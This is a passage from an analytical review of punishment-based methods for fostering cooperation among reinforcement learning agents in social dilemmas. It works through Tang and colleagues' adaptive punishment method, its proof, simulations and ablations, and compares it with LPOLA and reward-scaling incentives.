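where rᵢ is agent i's reward from the game at that step and H(σ) is the entropy, which is larger when σ is spread more evenly. The first term moves probability towards the actions that leave i worst off. The second, weighted by β, stops all of it from going to the single worst action. The best possible σ(a) is proportional to exp(−rᵢ(a)/β), so an action gets a higher probability the more it hurts agent i. After this training, the predictor stays fixed while the agent learns to play.

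An action counts as defection if σ(a) is above 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions. Defection therefore means any action that hurts the punisher more at that step than j's other options would. This works well in the Coin Game, where an agent loses 2 points as soon as another agent takes a coin of its colour. It would probably work badly in Harvest, because stripping a thin patch lowers rewards only later, and the training objective doesn't include later rewards. Tang and colleagues did not test Harvest or Cleanup.

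### How hard and how often

The strength of a punishment, w, is 0 for an action that does not count as defection. Otherwise it is

w = σ(a) / (the highest σ of any action).

The punisher pays wc and the target loses wδ, where c is the full fee and δ the full fine. If wᵢⱼ is the strength with which i punishes j, agent i's total reward for the step is

rᵢ − c · Σ wᵢⱼ − δ · Σ wⱼᵢ.

Tang and colleagues tried this in a five-player public goods game that also allowed contributions of 0.1 and 0.2. The strengths were 1 for keeping everything, 0.79 and 0.70 for the two small contributions, and 0 for contributing in full. The predictor outputs in the table are made up to match those strengths, and the losses assume the fee and fine of 0.7 from the ordinary version of the game.

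| Contribution | σ | Strength | Fine from each punisher | Fines from four punishers | Fines plus net cost of contributing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 2.21 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Each increase in its contribution leaves the target better off, so it could learn to contribute in stages. Tang and colleagues did not compare graded fines with flat ones, however, so it is unclear how much the grading helps.

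The scale is also relative, so the worst available action always has a strength of 1, however mild it is. If players could choose only between contributing 1 and contributing 0.9, those who gave 0.9 would face the full fine.

To decide how often to punish, an agent divides time into windows of equal length and records f, the rate at which the other agent defected in each. Punishment failed in window s if

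(fₛ ≥ fₛ₋₁ or |fₛ − average of earlier windows| < ε) and fₛ ≥ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In words, defection has not fallen since the previous window, or is still close to its long-run average, and has not almost disappeared. The probability of punishing a defection in window m is then

p = 1 − (number of failed windows so far) / (m − 1).

The first two windows (0 and 1) count as successes by default, and p starts at 1. The next table applies the rule, with ε at 0.05, to two invented agents, one that reforms after a slow start and one that always defects.

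| Window | Reforming agent's defection rate | Did punishment fail? | p for the reforming agent | p for the constant defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | No, by default | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | No, by default | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | No | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.02 | No | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.02 | No | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the reforming agent contributes 0.1 in window 3, each punisher has a 50 percent chance of paying 0.55, an expected fee of about 0.28. By window 6 that agent rarely gets fined because it rarely defects, although a defection would now be more likely to bring a fine. The constant defector gets fined less and less often, so over 20 windows an agent using the rule would spend about 5.5 windows' worth of fees punishing it instead of 20.

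### The proof and the simulations

Tang and colleagues prove that their agents converge to full contribution in the ordinary public goods game. Whether a player contributes or keeps, it receives the same share of what the others put in and pays the same fees for punishing them. These terms cancel, so, as before, 4δ must exceed 0.4, which means each punisher's fine must be above 0.1. Learning then raises the probability of contributing from any starting point.

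In the simulations, Tang and colleagues varied the fee and the fine from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1. A fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every fee. A fine of 0.2 did so only when the fee was 0.4 or less. They call these results highly consistent with the theory, but according to the proof the fee should make no difference.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to a fine of 0.2 deterring too weakly and a high fee making cooperation harder to learn. The adaptive rule may add to the problem. The proof assumes that all four other players fine every defection in full. If they fine only a share s of defections, the condition becomes 4sδ > 0.4, so a fine of 0.2 works only if they punish more than half. A player surrounded by defectors can pay four fees in a round, or 5.6 points at the highest setting, while contributing improves its payoff by at most 0.4. Such large and variable fees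 could obscure the benefit of contributing and slow learning. Each window without progress then counts as a failure and lowers p, perhaps to below one-half. The paper does not report p in these runs, so the adaptive rule's role is a guess.

### A decision the agents do not make

The fee cancels out of the proof because the learned policy does not control punishment. The policy chooses only whether to contribute, and the formula imposes the fines and deducts the fees. This design prevents agents from leaving punishment to others, as did the evolved tables of sanctions.

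It would return if agents could switch the formula off. A single fine of 0.7 outweighs the 0.4 gained by keeping the unit, so three of a free-rider's four punishers could stop, save their fees and still enjoy the contributions. The proof shows that a group cooperates if everyone follows the rule, but it doesn't explain why any member would adopt it.

In the grid games, agents have a more limited way to avoid the fees for punishing. An agent can fine only those it can see, and its policy learns from a total reward that includes the fees, so it could learn to keep defectors out of view. Tang and colleagues do not report whether any agents did.

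They criticise earlier methods for the "clearly unrealistic" assumption that punishing brings the punisher a reward. The assumption that agents cannot decline to punish is at least as strong.

### Four grid games and a plain punishing action

Tang and colleagues set the fee equal to the fine in every game and chose the amount to offset what an agent could gain by defecting.

| Game | Agents | Cooperation | Defection | Fine and fee |
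| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin Game | 2 | Leaving coins of the other's colour | Taking them | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a snow pile, which gives everyone 6 and costs the clearer 4 | Waiting for others to clear | 2.1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | Hunting a stag with at least one partner for 10 shared points | Hunting a hare alone for 1 point | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | Leaving forbidden berries alone | Taking them for 4 points each, which permanently cuts ordinary berries from 3 points to 1 | 0.7 |

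The adaptive method had the highest collective return, excluding fines and fees, in all four games, over five runs each. In Snowdrift, its agents cleared the snow faster than any others and came close to the maximum reward.

In four of the rival methods, agents could learn to use an ordinary punishing action. Independent actor-critic learners failed in every game. They took any coin, waited for others to clear the snow, hunted hares and never stopped the forbidden harvest. LOLA accounts for other agents' learning, and the social influence method of Jaques and colleagues rewards agents for affecting what others do. Both made partial progress in the Coin Game and learned to clear snow. D3C, in which agents mix one another's rewards into their own, reached cooperation in both of those games but more slowly than the adaptive agents. In Stag Hunt, its agents tended to wait until the last few steps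 and missed their chance to hunt together. In Foraging, it did worse than the independent learners.

The methods that made progress all had some other means of encouraging cooperation, so their success is weak evidence about the punishing action. The "RL Punish" baseline is a better test. Its agents had one network for playing and a second for choosing whom to punish, which learned to maximise the collective reward from the game. If that reward excluded fees, as it does elsewhere in the study, the fees did not deter the second network from punishing. That network was also rewarded for everybody's gains, so it had no incentive to leave punishing to others. RL Punish still failed in all four games. The most likely remaining obstacle is credit assignment, because a target changes its behaviour only over many training updates. Tang and colleagues give few details of how they tuned this baseline,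 so a better-tuned version might have done more.

These comparisons give the adaptive method one advantage, because its agents started with a rule for when punishing was worthwhile, while the other agents had to learn this.

### What the ablation leaves out

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. One version replaced the trained predictor with a random network. Another kept p at 1, so agents punished every defection they detected. The figures are collective returns, again excluding fines and fees.

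| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.960 | 439.283 |
| Random predictor | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
| p always 1 | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

The predictor is essential. With a random one, fines fell on arbitrary actions, and the Stag Hunt agents together earned less than the value of one hare. The Coin Game score is harder to interpret, because agents that take every coin also average about zero. Each coin gives its taker 1 point and, half the time, deducts 2 points from the other agent.

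Adapting the frequency of punishment seems to make no difference, with a gap of only 0.011 between the two versions, but this measure excludes the fees and fines that punishing less often is meant to reduce. A full-strength punishment in the Coin Game removes 2.2 points from the pair, which is 200 times that gap, and a dozen in an episode would cancel the whole return of 24.6.

*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) warns about this kind of measure, because a group can cooperate more and still be worse off after paying for the incentives. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) counts the losses to both punisher and punished, and says peer punishment "destroys value twice over".

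Tang and colleagues say the gap is small because agents trained together soon stop defecting, which leaves little to punish even when p stays at 1. If so, the adaptive rule saved little in these games, and measuring returns after fees and fines would confirm this.

The rule mattered more against opponents that could not learn. In the public goods game and Stag Hunt, an adaptive agent punished a constant defector often at first and then cut back, while the version with p fixed at 1 kept punishing it often. The adaptive agent spared a constant cooperator from the start. The reported results cover how often the agent punished, but not what it earned.

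### The risk of giving up

Punishing less preserves the punisher's payoff if the target cannot change. But the rule does not distinguish such a target from one that would defect more without fines. Suppose fines reduce an agent's defection from 80 to 40 percent and hold it there. Each further window at 40 percent counts as a failure, so p falls. If the agent then defects more because fines are rarer, that also counts as a failure and lowers p again. The decline would be slow because p averages over all past windows, but an opponent could profit by continuing to defect. The learning opponents in Tang and colleagues' tests came to cooperate, so the problem did not arise there.

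An older simulation suggests that stubborn punishers have an advantage for this reason. In *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014) let evolution shape what Q-learning agents found rewarding in a game of theft and retaliation. The agents typically evolved an urge to punish thieves that was too strong to unlearn, but a weaker reluctance to steal, so they could quickly learn to steal from anyone who did not punish. Human participants behaved similarly. In *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe the trade-off for both sides: a flexible player can adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also learn to act against its own interests.

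Punishment can also adapt in the opposite direction, falling when it has worked and rising when defection returns. The foresighted agents of 't Hoen and colleagues learned to do this from their own rewards. They estimated how others' cooperation had changed over the previous ten rounds and predicted the effect of punishing more or less. They usually punished too much at first, then cut back to save fees until the loss from falling cooperation exceeded the saving. Groups of four settled near full cooperation, with each agent prepared to punish about half of the defections it saw. However, their game had no map to explore, and the fee for punishing was only 0.1.

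In an evolutionary model, Perc and Szolnoki (2012) found that players who adjusted their punishment to the success of cooperation could deter both defectors and second-order free-riders at negligible overall cost.

### Paying the punisher instead

One of the baselines, LPOLA, has no fee for punishing. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien proposed it in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021) for simple games without a map. At each step, the simulation pairs agents at random. Each agent simultaneously chooses its own move and a move to penalise. If its partner makes that move, the penalty passes from the partner to the agent. An agent loses nothing by guessing wrong, so this is not costly punishment, and the transfers leave the group's total unchanged.

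Independent Q-learners reached full cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma after about 500 steps. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, more than 90 percent cooperated. Late in training, agents that could penalise others earned more than agents that could not, however many of each there were, so no agent gained by leaving punishment to others.

The points an agent earns for penalising do not depend on whether the target did anything wrong. In groups of 64 with a penalty of 160, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection. Around 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. With some 60 cooperators in the group, penalising cooperation earned roughly 150 points a step and penalising defection only about 10. The majority therefore passed up a large gain. If they had switched to penalising cooperation, cooperators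 would have become the main targets and defecting would have become profitable.

The agents probably stayed put because they had almost stopped experimenting. Their rate of random choices fell from 1 to 0.0001 over the 4,000 steps. Schmid and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the stability they saw in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where their payoff analysis found cycles and no stable equilibrium.

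In tests by Tang and colleagues, LPOLA did worse than independent learners in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging because its agents pursued the rewards for punishing and neglected the game. A map may make this worse, since an agent can earn these rewards by guessing any common movement, harmful or not. The reward for punishing in the Classifier Norm Model led to a similar failure in the Coin Game.

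### Fines of a fixed size

The adaptive method adjusts how often fines are imposed and their relative strength, but the designer sets the full amount in advance. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show why this is fragile. They analyse MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least 1 to guarantee an incentive to cooperate. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the dilemma is the same but the token must be worth at least 10. They note that the argument extends to any method with fixed incentives between agents. In their experiments with changing rewards, MATE lost much of its cooperation in all but one case and sometimes did worse than learners with no incentives.

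They did not test Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, but the same calculation applies. Taking a coin of the other agent's colour earns 1 and brings a fine of 1.1, for a net loss of 0.1. If coins were worth 2, taking one would bring a net gain of 0.9 even with a certain fine. In the public goods game, four fines of 0.7 would outweigh the gain from keeping until the stakes grew sevenfold, as long as everyone punished every time.

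Altmann and colleagues propose incentives that scale with the rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the announced one, and the agents use these differences to adjust both sides' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter and its victim in effect swap payoffs, so the victim gains from the penalty and punishing carries no fee. Cooperation survived most of the reward changes, and in the rest it dipped briefly and recovered quickly. But the agents must report their rewards truthfully, and a false reply could penalise an agent that had cooperated.
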